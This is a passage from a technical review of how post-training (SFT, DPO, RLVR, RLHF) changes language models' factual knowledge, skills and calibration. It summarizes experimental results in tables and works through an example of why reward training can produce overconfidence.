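Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found evidence for this second possibility. He compared six open base models with their post-trained versions, using simple classifiers called probes to test what information their internal activations contained. One task was to judge whether statements, including negated ones, were true. The probes distinguished true from false statements almost perfectly in every model, yet several base models did not use this information in their answers, and post-training corrected those answers.

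On another task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, post-training made the models' answers worse on average, although the probes still separated the two kinds of text well. Laubrock had checkpoints from each stage of training for two models, and these showed that the change in authorship judgments happened during SFT and involved the network's early layers. Post-training can therefore change layers far from a model's output and still preserve most of what the model represents about a text.

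In the same study, when the prompt stated how common AI texts were, the base models shifted the log-odds of their answers by less than the stated figure justified, while most of the post-trained models shifted them by more.

### What more examples add

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected to judging models by preference. They used SFT to train Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral base models on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions, with training sets of increasing size. Scores followed a power law, so each doubling of the examples multiplied the score by about the same factor. Formatting errors had mostly leveled off by 100 examples, but errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full training set (7,500 problems for mathematics).

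They also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of GSM8K and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time. GPT-4o did prefer the more accurate model on the multi-step questions, so preference isn't always misleading, but a method that can so heavily favor the model that is worse at mathematics is poor evidence about capabilities.

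It is less clear that the training created new abilities. More examples might have taught the models to reason or made them use an existing ability more reliably. Raghavendra and colleagues allow for both readings. Measuring pass@k on the base models would have helped to tell the two apart.

Their test of new facts is more direct. They collected 100 news events from after the base model's knowledge cutoff and wrote two questions about each. A direct question might ask which artist had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify (Miley Cyrus), and the matching two-step question would ask for that artist's father. They tested the base model and a version already tuned on older multi-step questions:

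| Source of the new facts | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Tuned, direct | Tuned, two-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 12% | 32% | 27% |
| SFT on the events | 65% | 37% | 81% | 55% |
| The event in the prompt | 49% | 34% | 86% | 71% |

The models were trained on the direct questions, so the two-step questions are the better test. Two-step scores rose by 25 and 28 points after SFT on the events, so SFT put new facts into the weights and the models could use some of them. However, the base model missed half the direct questions even when given the event, so some of its errors came from not answering properly. The tuned model also got 32% right before it had seen any of the events, so some answers must have been guessable or already in its training data.

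The experiment shows that post-training can add facts. This doesn't refute the original hypothesis that a model's knowledge comes "almost entirely" from pretraining, which was about turning a model into an assistant. That process seldom involves teaching the model about recent events.

### Lambert's two objections

Lambert makes a similar complaint about LIMA. He writes that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on chat leaderboards, but that these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks, which is why Meta wouldn't train its own chat models on LIMA's data alone. His own view is that post-training draws out potential the base model already has. As evidence, he cites OLMoE Instruct, a small open model whose second version raised the average benchmark score from 35 to 48 while most of the pretraining stayed the same.

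Lambert has changed his view of how far this "elicitation theory" extends. In an earlier Interconnects essay, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he called the success of reinforcement learning the theory's ultimate endorsement, because a few thousand mathematics prompts could do more than millions of worked solutions. In the textbook, he expects the theory to hold only for lighter post-training. DeepSeek's R1 used 147,000 GPU hours for reinforcement learning, about 5% of the 2.8 million used for pretraining, and he expects post-training to keep growing.

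Lambert also objects to treating style as trivial. In *Beyond “Just Style”*, he argues that style is closely tied to what information is, and that people get real value from a clearer or livelier answer. He compares answers to a question about RLHF from two versions of Tülu 3 70B, one trained with SFT only and the other with SFT and then DPO. The answers contain similar information, but the DPO model's is longer and more structured. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis can accept all of this, since it concerns the value of post-training and not where the model's knowledge comes from.

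Preference training matters for confidence because it can evidently make answers more appealing while the model gets more of them wrong. Lambert quotes the developers of Alibaba's early Qwen models, who found that DPO improved human preference ratings but lowered benchmark scores. He also notes that longer answers can seem more trustworthy to people who judge them quickly.

### Task complexity

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, replied to the critics by giving the hypothesis a precise definition. They define the complexity of a task T at a target score δ as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that reaches that score:

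C(T, δ) = min {length of P : score of P on T ≥ δ}

C(T, δ | θ) is the same quantity when the program can use a model's weights θ without counting them toward its length. Under the hypothesis, many tasks that would otherwise need a very long program need only a short one once a pretrained model is available.

No algorithm can find the shortest program in general, so they built many programs and measured them. Each one gives an upper bound. The programs belong to three families:

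- Data programs contain training examples. They fine-tune the model on these examples and then use it to answer. The model itself compresses the examples, so text that it finds predictable takes up few bits.
- Parameter programs contain a small set of extra weights to add to the model.
- Inference-control programs contain a prompt and leave the weights alone.

This puts LIMA's thousand examples and URIAL's prompt on the same scale. For Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, prompts did best at the shortest lengths, training examples at intermediate lengths, and extra weights at the longest.

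Without adaptation, the three base models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A 151-kilobyte program brought the base model Olmo 3 32B to 78.4%, and a program of only 545 bytes (4,358 bits) was enough for 72.2%. The Python script itself took up at least 2,832 of those bits, which left less than 200 bytes for the examples. By comparison, Olmo 3 7B was pretrained on about 24 terabytes of text.

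Post-training shortened the programs by orders of magnitude. The base version of Olmo 3 7B needed a program of about 5 million bits (625 kilobytes) to reach its best score on GSM8K. For the post-trained version, going beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference to the score. Part of this drop may be due to the GSM8K training data that the developers included in post-training.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the definition to answer two earlier criticisms. Raghavendra and colleagues had found that scores keep rising with more data. Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that this fits the hypothesis, because reaching a high score may take more information than reaching a moderate one. They also see no reason to restrict "superficial" to changes in the final layer, as Chen and colleagues did. When they tested that method, it gave longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives did.

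### Whether little information means no new knowledge

A short program shows that a task needs little information beyond what the base model holds. It doesn't show that the added information is zero, and by Vergara-Browne and colleagues' own definition it isn't. They define the information a model contains about a task as C(T, δ) − C(T, δ | θ). When this is compared before and after post-training, the first term cancels:

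information added = C(T, δ | base model) − C(T, δ | post-trained model)

The finding that post-training shortens the program therefore means that post-training adds information about the task. For Olmo 3 7B on GSM8K, the estimated addition is roughly 5 million bits, which is tiny compared with the pretraining data. This estimate is the difference between two upper bounds, so the true amount could be larger or smaller.

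Facts also take up very little space. Suppose a base model gives each of 100 true answers a probability of one in a billion. Encoding each answer then takes about 30 bits, so all 100 take about 3,000 bits, not counting the questions. That is less than the 4,358-bit program, even though every fact would be new to the model for practical purposes.

We therefore can't distinguish elicitation from new knowledge by program length, but the program's contents can help. Two worked mathematics problems in a prompt don't contain the method for every problem in the test, so most of it must have come from the base model. If a task instead requires obscure facts that pretraining never covered, the program has to include them, and it gets longer with every fact. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested mainly mathematics, English-to-French translation and instruction following, all of which web text covers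 well, so their results provide little evidence about domains it covers thinly.

Most of this evidence also concerns SFT or prompting, and RLHF is a different kind of training. Lin et al. and Chen et al. did study Llama-2-chat, but that model had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so comparing it with the base model doesn't separate the effects of the two. Raghavendra et al. leave RLHF to future work.

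In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used RLVR to train only 13 parameters (26 bytes) on top of a frozen Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which raised its GSM8K score from 76% to 91%. SFT with the same 13 parameters reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues argue that SFT, unlike a reward, makes a model absorb every detail of the example answers, relevant or not.

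The 26-byte update could hold only about 31 birth years at 6.6 bits each, far too little to teach arithmetic, so nearly all of the skill must already have been in the model. That model had been through instruction training, so the skill may not have come from pretraining alone. The size of the GSM8K gain is also uncertain, because the paper elsewhere lists the model's score before this training as 88.2%, a figure from another group's evaluation. The average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when 13 numbers were trained, and to 55.2% when all 7.6 billion weights were trained. Llama models needed larger updates than Qwen models on GSM8K, possibly because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems.

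## Training experiments on factual recall and new skills

Facts are a better test than arithmetic of whether post-training adds knowledge, because no general method lets a model work out facts it hasn't learned. If training on some facts makes a model better at answering questions about others, it can't have learned those other answers from that training. Either the model already stored them or it has become better at guessing.

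Most of these experiments reward correct answers (RLVR) rather than answers people prefer. They therefore show how post-training affects recall when the reward tracks the truth, and are weaker evidence about RLHF.

### Correctness rewards and unseen facts

Yang and colleagues started from the instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They prompted each model to answer with a single name or phrase and no reasoning. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each answer with the answer key, and the reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. To keep training facts out of the test, Yang and colleagues found the training questions most similar to each test question and removed the test question if any of them covered the same fact.

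They used four question sets. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, TriviaQA of trivia, and PopQA of questions about people and things, many of them obscure. SimpleQA is the set of short, difficult questions that Wei and colleagues built. These are the results for Llama:

| Training | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond instruction training | 30.2% | 63.5% | 23.5% | 5.4% |
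| SFT on the right answers | 29.5% | 62.4% | 29.5% | 5.4% |
| DPO | 30.5% | 64.4% | 24.5% | 5.1% |
| Rejection fine-tuning | 36.7% | 65.2% | 27.8% | 5.5% |
| Reinforcement learning with correctness rewards | 46.4% | 69.9% | 31.4% | 4.7% |

(In rejection fine-tuning, the model samples several answers, discards the wrong ones and trains on a right one, then repeats the process.)

The other two models gained 13 to 14 points on Natural Questions, and Qwen2.5 72B rose from 34.6% to 49.6%. Training on one question set also improved accuracy on the others, apart from SimpleQA. Taking the most common of 32 sampled answers, which requires no training, raised accuracy only slightly.

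DPO barely changed accuracy, but this result is weak evidence about human preferences because the training data contained none. Each pair contrasted the correct answer with the wrong answer that the starting model gave most often in 16 samples. The pairs also stayed fixed, while reinforcement learning kept sampling new answers from the latest version of the model.

Part of the measured gain may come from phrasing. Human annotators checked 100 answers from before training and 100 from after. The judge model accepted 45 of the answers from before training and 59 of those from after, a gain of 14 points, while the humans accepted 56 and 64, a gain of 8. The judge never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected more correct ones before training than after. These samples are too small to correct the measured gain precisely.

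The result also depends heavily on the reward. When Yang and colleagues replaced the judge with a strict text match, Llama reached only 32.1% on Natural Questions, because correct answers that were worded differently received no reward. A reward model fitted to human preferences tracks correctness much less closely than either the judge or the text match, so RLHF may not improve recall in the same way.

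Reinforcement learning improved results least on SimpleQA, where the starting models had the least knowledge. They got only 4% to 5% of questions right, and training changed that by less than a percentage point in either direction. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the scarcity of right answers to reward, the same difficulty behind the base model barrier for long answers.

### Facts that never appeared in 128 samples

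To find out which failures the training repaired, Yang and colleagues drew 128 answers per question from each starting model and counted the right ones, a number they call the fact's accessibility. Among Natural Questions items that the model had missed in its ordinary answer, training repaired about 52% of the failures when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the 128 samples, and about 84% when it had appeared in at least 65. Even when the right answer had never appeared, training repaired 6% to 13%.

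Repeated sampling gave similar results. With one or two samples, a trained model found as many right answers as its starting model did with 16 or 32. By 256 samples, the gap had narrowed considerably but not closed. Lucky guesses by the starting model probably account for some of the narrowing.

Yang and colleagues also grouped the training questions by how many of 128 sampled answers were right, then trained a separate model on an equal number of questions from each group. Questions with no right samples made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone recovered 83% of the gain from the full training set. Questions with 3 to 64 right samples recovered 70%, and those with 65 or more recovered 31%. The hardest questions were therefore nearly sufficient on their own, but these percentages aren't shares of the gain, since they add up to 184%.

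The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), helps to explain this. GRPO samples several answers to each question, five in this case, and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all five are right, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. This soon happens with easy questions. The model also learns nothing from a hard question while all five answers are wrong, but if one is right, it scores well above the average and GRPO reinforces it.

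Correct answers that never appeared in 128 samples do turn up during training. By the usual 95% bound, a count of zero in 128 samples is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. An answer with a true rate of 1% has a 28% chance of never appearing in 128 samples, and a 33% chance of appearing at least once in the 40 attempts per question over eight passes through the data. One success makes the answer more likely in later attempts. The average reward on these questions started close to zero and rose throughout training.

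Yang and colleagues conclude that the models stored some of these facts all along. The test questions are better evidence for this than the training questions, because training never rewarded answers about the facts they test. The rising reward on training questions doesn't establish the conclusion, because rewards can also teach a fact that the model first guessed by luck. *Inside-Out* adds independent support, since its classifier picked out true answers that a model had failed to produce in 1,000 samples.

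Guessing may explain part of the 6% to 13%. Training could teach a model what sort of answer is usually correct in a question set, so that more of its guesses are right. The judge may also have wrongly rejected some correct answers among the original 128. Some of the missing facts were probably stored, but this experiment can't show how many.

### Common facts and rare facts

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, designed a test that makes guessing a less likely explanation. They counted how often the subject and answer of each PopQA question occur together in a large body of text. They then trained the model on questions whose subject and answer never occurred together, and tested it on questions whose subject and answer often did. Both sets included only questions that the model had missed in three attempts.

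The training and test questions also covered different kinds of relation. For example, if the training questions were about birthplaces, none of the test questions were, so learning which birthplaces are common couldn't help on the test.

Reinforcement learning with GRPO on the rare facts raised accuracy on the frequent ones from zero to 10.1% for Qwen3-8B and to 7.1% for the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. SFT on the same data reached only 1.0% and 0.6%. The starting score is zero by construction, so any new attempt would probably produce a few right answers, but the SFT results suggest that this effect is small.

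This is good evidence that the training improved access to facts the models had already stored. The improvement is limited, since both models still missed about 90% of the test questions. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are only a proxy for what a model saw in pretraining. A test on held-out rare facts could strengthen the case, but if accuracy on those rose just as much, better guessing would be the likelier cause.

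Zhang and colleagues also tested which part of reinforcement learning makes it work. Training Qwen3-8B to imitate a fixed set of its own correct answers brought it to only 2.4%. Imitating correct answers sampled from the current model for every batch brought it to 9.6%. GRPO, which also makes worse answers less likely, did no better within the margin of error. Yang and colleagues, however, attribute GRPO's advantage to making wrong answers less likely, because rejection fine-tuning did much worse than GRPO in their experiments. The results may differ because Yang and colleagues drew new samples only once per round of training. GRPO fell to 7.7% when Zhang and colleagues refreshed its samples once per pass through the data.

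RLHF also usually trains on the model's own newly generated answers, so whether it would improve recall depends on how often labelers, and the reward model trained on their preferences, rate the true answer higher. Zhang and colleagues didn't test that.

### Reasoning as a way to reach facts

Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as traversal, in which the model learns to reach a fact by recalling related ones first. Their example is medical procedure code 57.95, which stands for replacing a urinary catheter. A reasoning model recalled the chapter of the classification, then the range of codes, then the procedure. A model without reasoning training tried to recall the description directly and got it wrong.

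On multiple-choice questions about such codes, DeepSeek-V3 scored 54.1% and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 77.8%. A prompt that told both models to go through the hierarchy step by step raised V3's score to 71.7% and left R1's almost unchanged at 79.2%. The prompt didn't contain the codes' descriptions, so V3 must have already stored many of the facts it had failed to recall. The two models differ in more than one stage of training, so the original gap can't be attributed to reinforcement learning alone.

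Ma and Hewitt, in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained this kind of recall directly. They let GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, reason before answering TriviaQA questions and rewarded it for correct answers. The share of answers that exactly matched the key rose from 36.5% to 63.6%. Under a looser measure, which extracts the answer from the reply and accepts it if it contains the correct answer, the share rose only from 60.1% to 70.0%. Much of the larger gain therefore came from writing answers in the expected form.

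On the looser measure, accuracy also rose by 4.2 points on Natural Questions and 2.1 points on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The increase on SimpleQA, from 3.5% to 4.1%, was not statistically significant.

The trained model's reasoning was only slightly longer, averaging 107 tokens instead of 94, and Ma and Hewitt found that the right answer often just appeared earlier. This doesn't look much like better traversal. *Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) identifies two ways reasoning helps with simple facts. The extra tokens let the network do more computation, whatever they contain, and writing down related facts makes the right answer easier to recall. The first could explain gains that aren't visible in the text of the reasoning.

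### Rewards that teach false facts

When a model reasons before it answers, training can reinforce false statements in the reasoning. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, but training makes every token of a rewarded response more likely. If a model writes that Everest is in Arizona and then correctly answers "Mount Everest", training reinforces both the false statement and the correct answer.

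Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, measured how much models retain the false statements they generate during post-training. They trained six open models with GRPO, rewarding correct answers, on TriviaQA and QuALITY, a set of questions about stories and articles. For QuALITY, they first trained base models on the stories and articles. GPT-4.1-mini then extracted false statements from responses with correct final answers and turned each into a multiple-choice question that included the false statement as an option.

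Each falsehood gets a memorization score:

average recall at later checkpoints − recall just before the falsehood was rewarded

Recall is 1 if the model picks the falsehood and 0 if it picks another option. The average score was 4.83 percentage points. It was 0.17 for unrewarded falsehoods that the models produced on questions outside the training set. These serve as a control because training can make a model favor its own statements whether or not they were rewarded.

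Retracting a falsehood made almost no difference to its score. On TriviaQA, the only dataset where Atmakuru and Goyal could test this, falsehoods that the model later retracted scored about 3.8 points, compared with about 3.9 for the rest. Further training didn't remove the falsehoods, and a weak KL penalty lowered the average score on QuALITY by only 0.52 points.

Atmakuru and Goyal also replaced one of the wrong options with "None of the above", which was then the correct choice. After the falsehood had been rewarded, the models chose "None of the above" less often, with an average drop of 7.23 percentage points, from about 30% of questions to 22%. The test measures how willing models are to pick a false option instead of rejecting them all. It doesn't measure stated confidence or calibration, but it does show that rewarding correct answers in training can make models more committed to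 particular errors.

A model that picks a falsehood from a list may never write it unprompted. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this, but they also found that the probability of generating the falsehood rose sharply after it was rewarded.

The effect was strongest on the hardest questions, probably because GRPO reinforces a right answer more strongly when right answers are rare. This complicates Yang and colleagues' advice to favor hard questions when training for recall, because their models answered without reasoning and so made no intermediate claims that training could reinforce. In reasoning models, the questions that improve recall most could also teach the most falsehoods.

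A reward model in RLHF also scores the whole response, so in principle training would reinforce a false sentence in an answer that labelers liked. This is an extrapolation, since these experiments used only correctness rewards.

### Supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

SFT can teach a model facts more directly, because the example answers contain them. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects facts the model already had. They used Google's PaLM 2-S base model and questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts.

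The researchers first asked the base model each question with ten different prompts, taking one ordinary answer and 16 random samples for each prompt. They classed a fact as highly known if all ten ordinary answers were right, maybe known if some but not all were, weakly known if only random samples were right, and unknown if no answer was right. Of the facts tested, 36% were unknown.

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it answered every training question correctly, so SFT had added the unknown facts, but its accuracy on new questions had fallen.

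The damage is clearest when all the training examples come from one category. The table gives accuracy on test questions, whose facts did not appear in training:

| Facts used for SFT | All test facts, stopped early | All test facts, 50 passes | Highly known test facts, stopped early | Highly known test facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
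| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After memorizing only unknown facts, the model missed 44% of questions on facts that the base model had answered correctly with every prompt. A regression over training sets with different mixtures gave

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (share of examples that are known and learned) − 8.3 × (share that are unknown and learned)

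So learning an unknown example hurt the model about as much as learning a known one helped it. Gekhman and colleagues also found that filtering out unknown examples removed most of the risk of training for too long.

Gekhman and colleagues conclude that models get most of their facts from pretraining and that SFT mainly teaches them to use those facts. Their results support this as a description of what works well, but they also show that SFT can add facts if a developer accepts some loss of accuracy. That loss is most relevant in domains where the model knows little, because expert-written answers there are likely to contain many facts it lacks. The study measured accuracy, not confidence. It counts the lost accuracy as hallucination because the model gives wrong answers to questions it could previously answer.

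In a footnote, Gekhman and colleagues suggest that DPO might carry the same risk as SFT, since its preferred answers can also contain new facts, but they didn't test it.

### How much recall ordinary post-training loses

Those experiments pushed SFT to an extreme. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) mainly study a method for training small models on the output of larger ones, but they also report results for an ordinary OLMo 2 1B model at each stage of a standard post-training sequence. After pretraining and a further period of next-token training on selected text, the model went through SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR.

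| Stage | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SimpleQA | Average of the three | GSM8K (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 56.7% | 25.5% | 8.7% | 30.3% | 40.4% |
| After SFT | 56.3% | 21.7% | 8.2% | 28.7% | 45.2% |
| After DPO | 55.4% | 21.5% | 7.7% | 28.2% | 52.4% |
| After first RLVR round | 54.5% | 21.7% | 8.0% | 28.1% | 69.1% |
| After second RLVR round | 53.3% | 21.6% | 7.5% | 27.5% | 67.0% |

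Average recall fell by 2.8 points, with more than half of the drop during SFT and about half a point during DPO. Over the same stages, the model's score in grade-school mathematics rose by 27 points. This result comes from one small model, but it fits the view that ordinary post-training improves skills and adds no facts overall. The RLVR rounds didn't improve recall, whereas RLVR did in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, who rewarded factual answers specifically.

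Test scores can fall without any loss of facts. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, the same model's score fell from 41.1% to 31.1% in the first RLVR round. Its average recall on open questions barely changed, so the model had probably become worse at taking the exam. *CapTrack* (2026) reports that stored knowledge fell by 4.3% for Llama models and 11.3% for Gemma models after SFT on instructions in its legal-domain experiments, but the losses came mostly from mathematics and coding tests. DPO largely preserved this knowledge.

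In the same experiments, performance fell much more in other languages, by about 9% under DPO and by up to 29.4% under SFT. Researchers often use other languages as a proxy for domains where a model knows little, so post-training may do the most damage where the model knew least to begin with.

Correctness rewards seem to cause less forgetting than SFT. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compared the two across several models and tasks, and SFT caused larger drops in scores on tasks outside the training. The evidence here on training with human preferences is second-hand. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) lists a 2024 study, *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, which found that RLHF causes forgetting and that averaging models reduces it. The same list includes a study by Kotha and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning changes how a model identifies the task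 in a prompt and doesn't erase its abilities. If that holds for facts, a better prompt should recover some of the recall lost in post-training.

### Whether RLVR teaches new skills

The dispute over skills is similar, but a skill can be new even if the model already had all its parts. According to *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that RLVR models do much better than their base models on a single attempt, but that the advantage often disappears when both get many attempts. This suggests that RLVR mostly turns rare successes into reliable ones. Because a base model can reach the right final answer by luck, Yue and colleagues also checked a sample of its successful solutions for sound reasoning.

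In 2025, Yuan and colleagues produced evidence against the view that reinforcement learning only reshapes a model's existing output probabilities. They taught models two functions, f and g, separately and withheld the combination f(g(x)). Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) then taught the models to combine the functions, and the ability carried over to new settings.

Qu argues that both results can be right, because the effect of RLVR depends on what the model can already do. If the model occasionally produces complete solutions, RLVR makes them common. If it has mastered the separate steps but rarely combines them, RLVR can teach the combination only if some complete solution appears during training. If it lacks one of the steps, it usually needs other training first. Qu's account is close to Li and Liu's idea of accessible support but adds a separate test of the component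 skills.

To test the proposal, Qu used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Qu trained three small models with SFT on F alone or on both operations, and gave some of them a few hundred examples of combined problems. All of them then went through the same RLVR training, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows accuracy on new combined problems before and after RLVR:

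| SFT before RLVR | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, plus 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

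The three models had learned both operations almost perfectly but still scored zero on combined problems, and only Gemma learned anything from RLVR. Qu checked Gemma's training logs and found that it could solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples, which was apparently enough for it to start learning.

Where the starting model rarely succeeded, RLVR improved more than first-attempt accuracy. For Qwen3 with F and 300 combined examples, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 samples rose from 3% to 38%. Judged over 64 attempts, the model gained a skill, but with many more attempts per problem, the same change might look like sharpening of what it could already do.

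Testing the component skills was less useful. The models trained on F and 300 combined examples almost always failed when asked to apply G by itself, yet they used G correctly in some complete solutions. Qu concedes that measurements of the separate skills haven't yet been shown to predict anything that the rate of complete solutions doesn't.

These experiments trained small models on an artificial task, where a program could check every step. Human labelers rarely have such a check, so preference training may reinforce fluent solutions that contain mistakes.

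## Why training on likelihood calibrates a model and training on reward need not

Post-training can change which answers a model gives even where it adds no facts, and the model's confidence may not match its accuracy afterward. This is partly because the training objectives differ. Pretraining and SFT minimize log loss, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is right. Training on right-or-wrong rewards maximizes the average reward, so a model that can't tell which answer is right scores highest by always giving its best guess.

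### Log loss and reward in one example

Suppose a model has to name the capitals of many obscure districts, each with three towns. It can rank the towns by size but has no other useful information. The largest town is the capital in 50% of districts, the middle one in 30% and the smallest in 20%. Call these shares q1, q2 and q3, and call the model's probabilities for the three towns p1, p2 and p3. Since the model can't tell the districts apart, it uses the same three probabilities for every district.

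The log loss on a question is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Its average over all the districts is

−Σ qi ln pi = −Σ qi ln qi + KL(q ‖ p)

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the model, and the KL divergence is zero only when p equals q. The loss is therefore lowest when the model gives the three towns 50%, 30% and 20%, which makes it calibrated.

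Now suppose the model samples one town and earns a reward of 1 if it is the capital and 0 if it isn't. The average reward is

Σ qi pi

The average reward is linear in the model's probabilities. Moving one percentage point from the smallest town to the largest adds 0.003 to it, no matter how much has already moved. The average reward is therefore highest when all the probability is on the largest town, which makes the model 100% confident and right half the time.

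A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster can get the best expected score only by reporting the probabilities they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, list the logarithmic score and the Brier score as strictly proper. The linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is not proper at all. They write that it "encourages overprediction at the modes", meaning the outcomes the forecaster thinks most likely. The average reward in the example is a linear score.

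They also discuss a zero-one score, which is 1 if the outcome the forecaster rated most likely happens and 0 otherwise. It is proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts with the same most likely outcome get the same score. Training that graded only a model's top answer would not push the model to raise its confidence in that answer. In the example, that push comes from grading random samples, as RLHF and RLVR normally do.

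### When certainty is justified

The example depends on the model not knowing some of the capitals. If training taught it the capital of every district, the best policy would put 100% probability on the right town each time, and that confidence would be calibrated. The model is overconfident when it is just as certain on questions whose answers it hasn't learned.

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that this is likely. A network's outputs change smoothly with its input, so near-certainty on the training questions carries over to similar questions, including some that the model gets wrong. They also prove that if a model is already overconfident, and its more confident responses tend to be right more often, the direction of training that most improves accuracy conflicts with the one that most improves calibration. In the district example, a model that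 gives the largest town 72% can still earn more reward by raising that to 80%, which makes its calibration worse.

Their training run is consistent with this. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on math problems and tested it on a 2024 math competition. Average confidence, computed from token probabilities, rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the part of the calibration error due to overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

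They go too far in claiming that, without a term that rewards variety, every optimal policy puts all its probability on a single response. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that a right-or-wrong reward is the same for every correct response, so any mixture of correct responses is optimal. Among these mixtures, a very weak KL penalty selects the base model's distribution restricted to correct responses.

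Dymetman also explains why training may not reach this ideal. In one of his examples, a policy close to the ideal gives correct responses 93% of the time, while another puts 88% of its probability on a single response and is correct 98% of the time. If the penalty is weak enough, the second policy scores higher on the objective. A network that can't match the ideal exactly may therefore end up with very little variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes another pressure against variety. Each response's update is proportional to its current probability, so a response that starts out slightly more probable than the others increases its lead even when the rewards are equal.

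This disagreement matters less for calibration than for variety. If a question has one right answer, all correct responses state it, so every optimal policy gives that answer with 100% confidence, however many wordings it uses.

### Sharpening without new knowledge

Reward training usually stops well short of putting all the probability on one answer. A simple way to model the partial change is to raise each probability to a power above 1 and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. This is called sharpening. Starting from the calibrated model in the district example, it gives:

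| Power | Probabilities of the three towns | Accuracy of the top answer | Accuracy of one random sample | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calibrated) | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 50% | 38% | 1.03 |
| 2.5 | 0.72, 0.20, 0.07 | 50% | 44% | 1.16 |
| 5 | 0.92, 0.07, 0.01 | 50% | 48% | 1.77 |
| No limit | 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 50% | Infinite |

At a power of 2.5, the model's confidence in its top answer rises by 22 points, but that answer is still right only half the time, so the expected calibration error rises from zero to 0.22. Yet accuracy on a test that samples one answer per question would rise from 38% to 44%, because the model gives its best guess more often. A benchmark score can therefore improve even when the model has learned nothing about any district.

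Sharpening can't explain every gain from reward training. It never changes which answer is most probable, so it can't raise accuracy above what the model would get by always giving that answer. In Yang and colleagues' experiments on factual recall, rewarding correct answers raised accuracy far more than taking the most common of 32 sampled answers did, so most of the gain must have come from changes in which answer was most probable.

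Sharpening is also reversible. Dividing the logarithms of 0.72, 0.20 and 0.07 by 2.5 and rescaling gives back 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The 2.5 is called a temperature. *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling* (Lamb et al., 2025) found that a single well-chosen temperature improves the calibration of real models.

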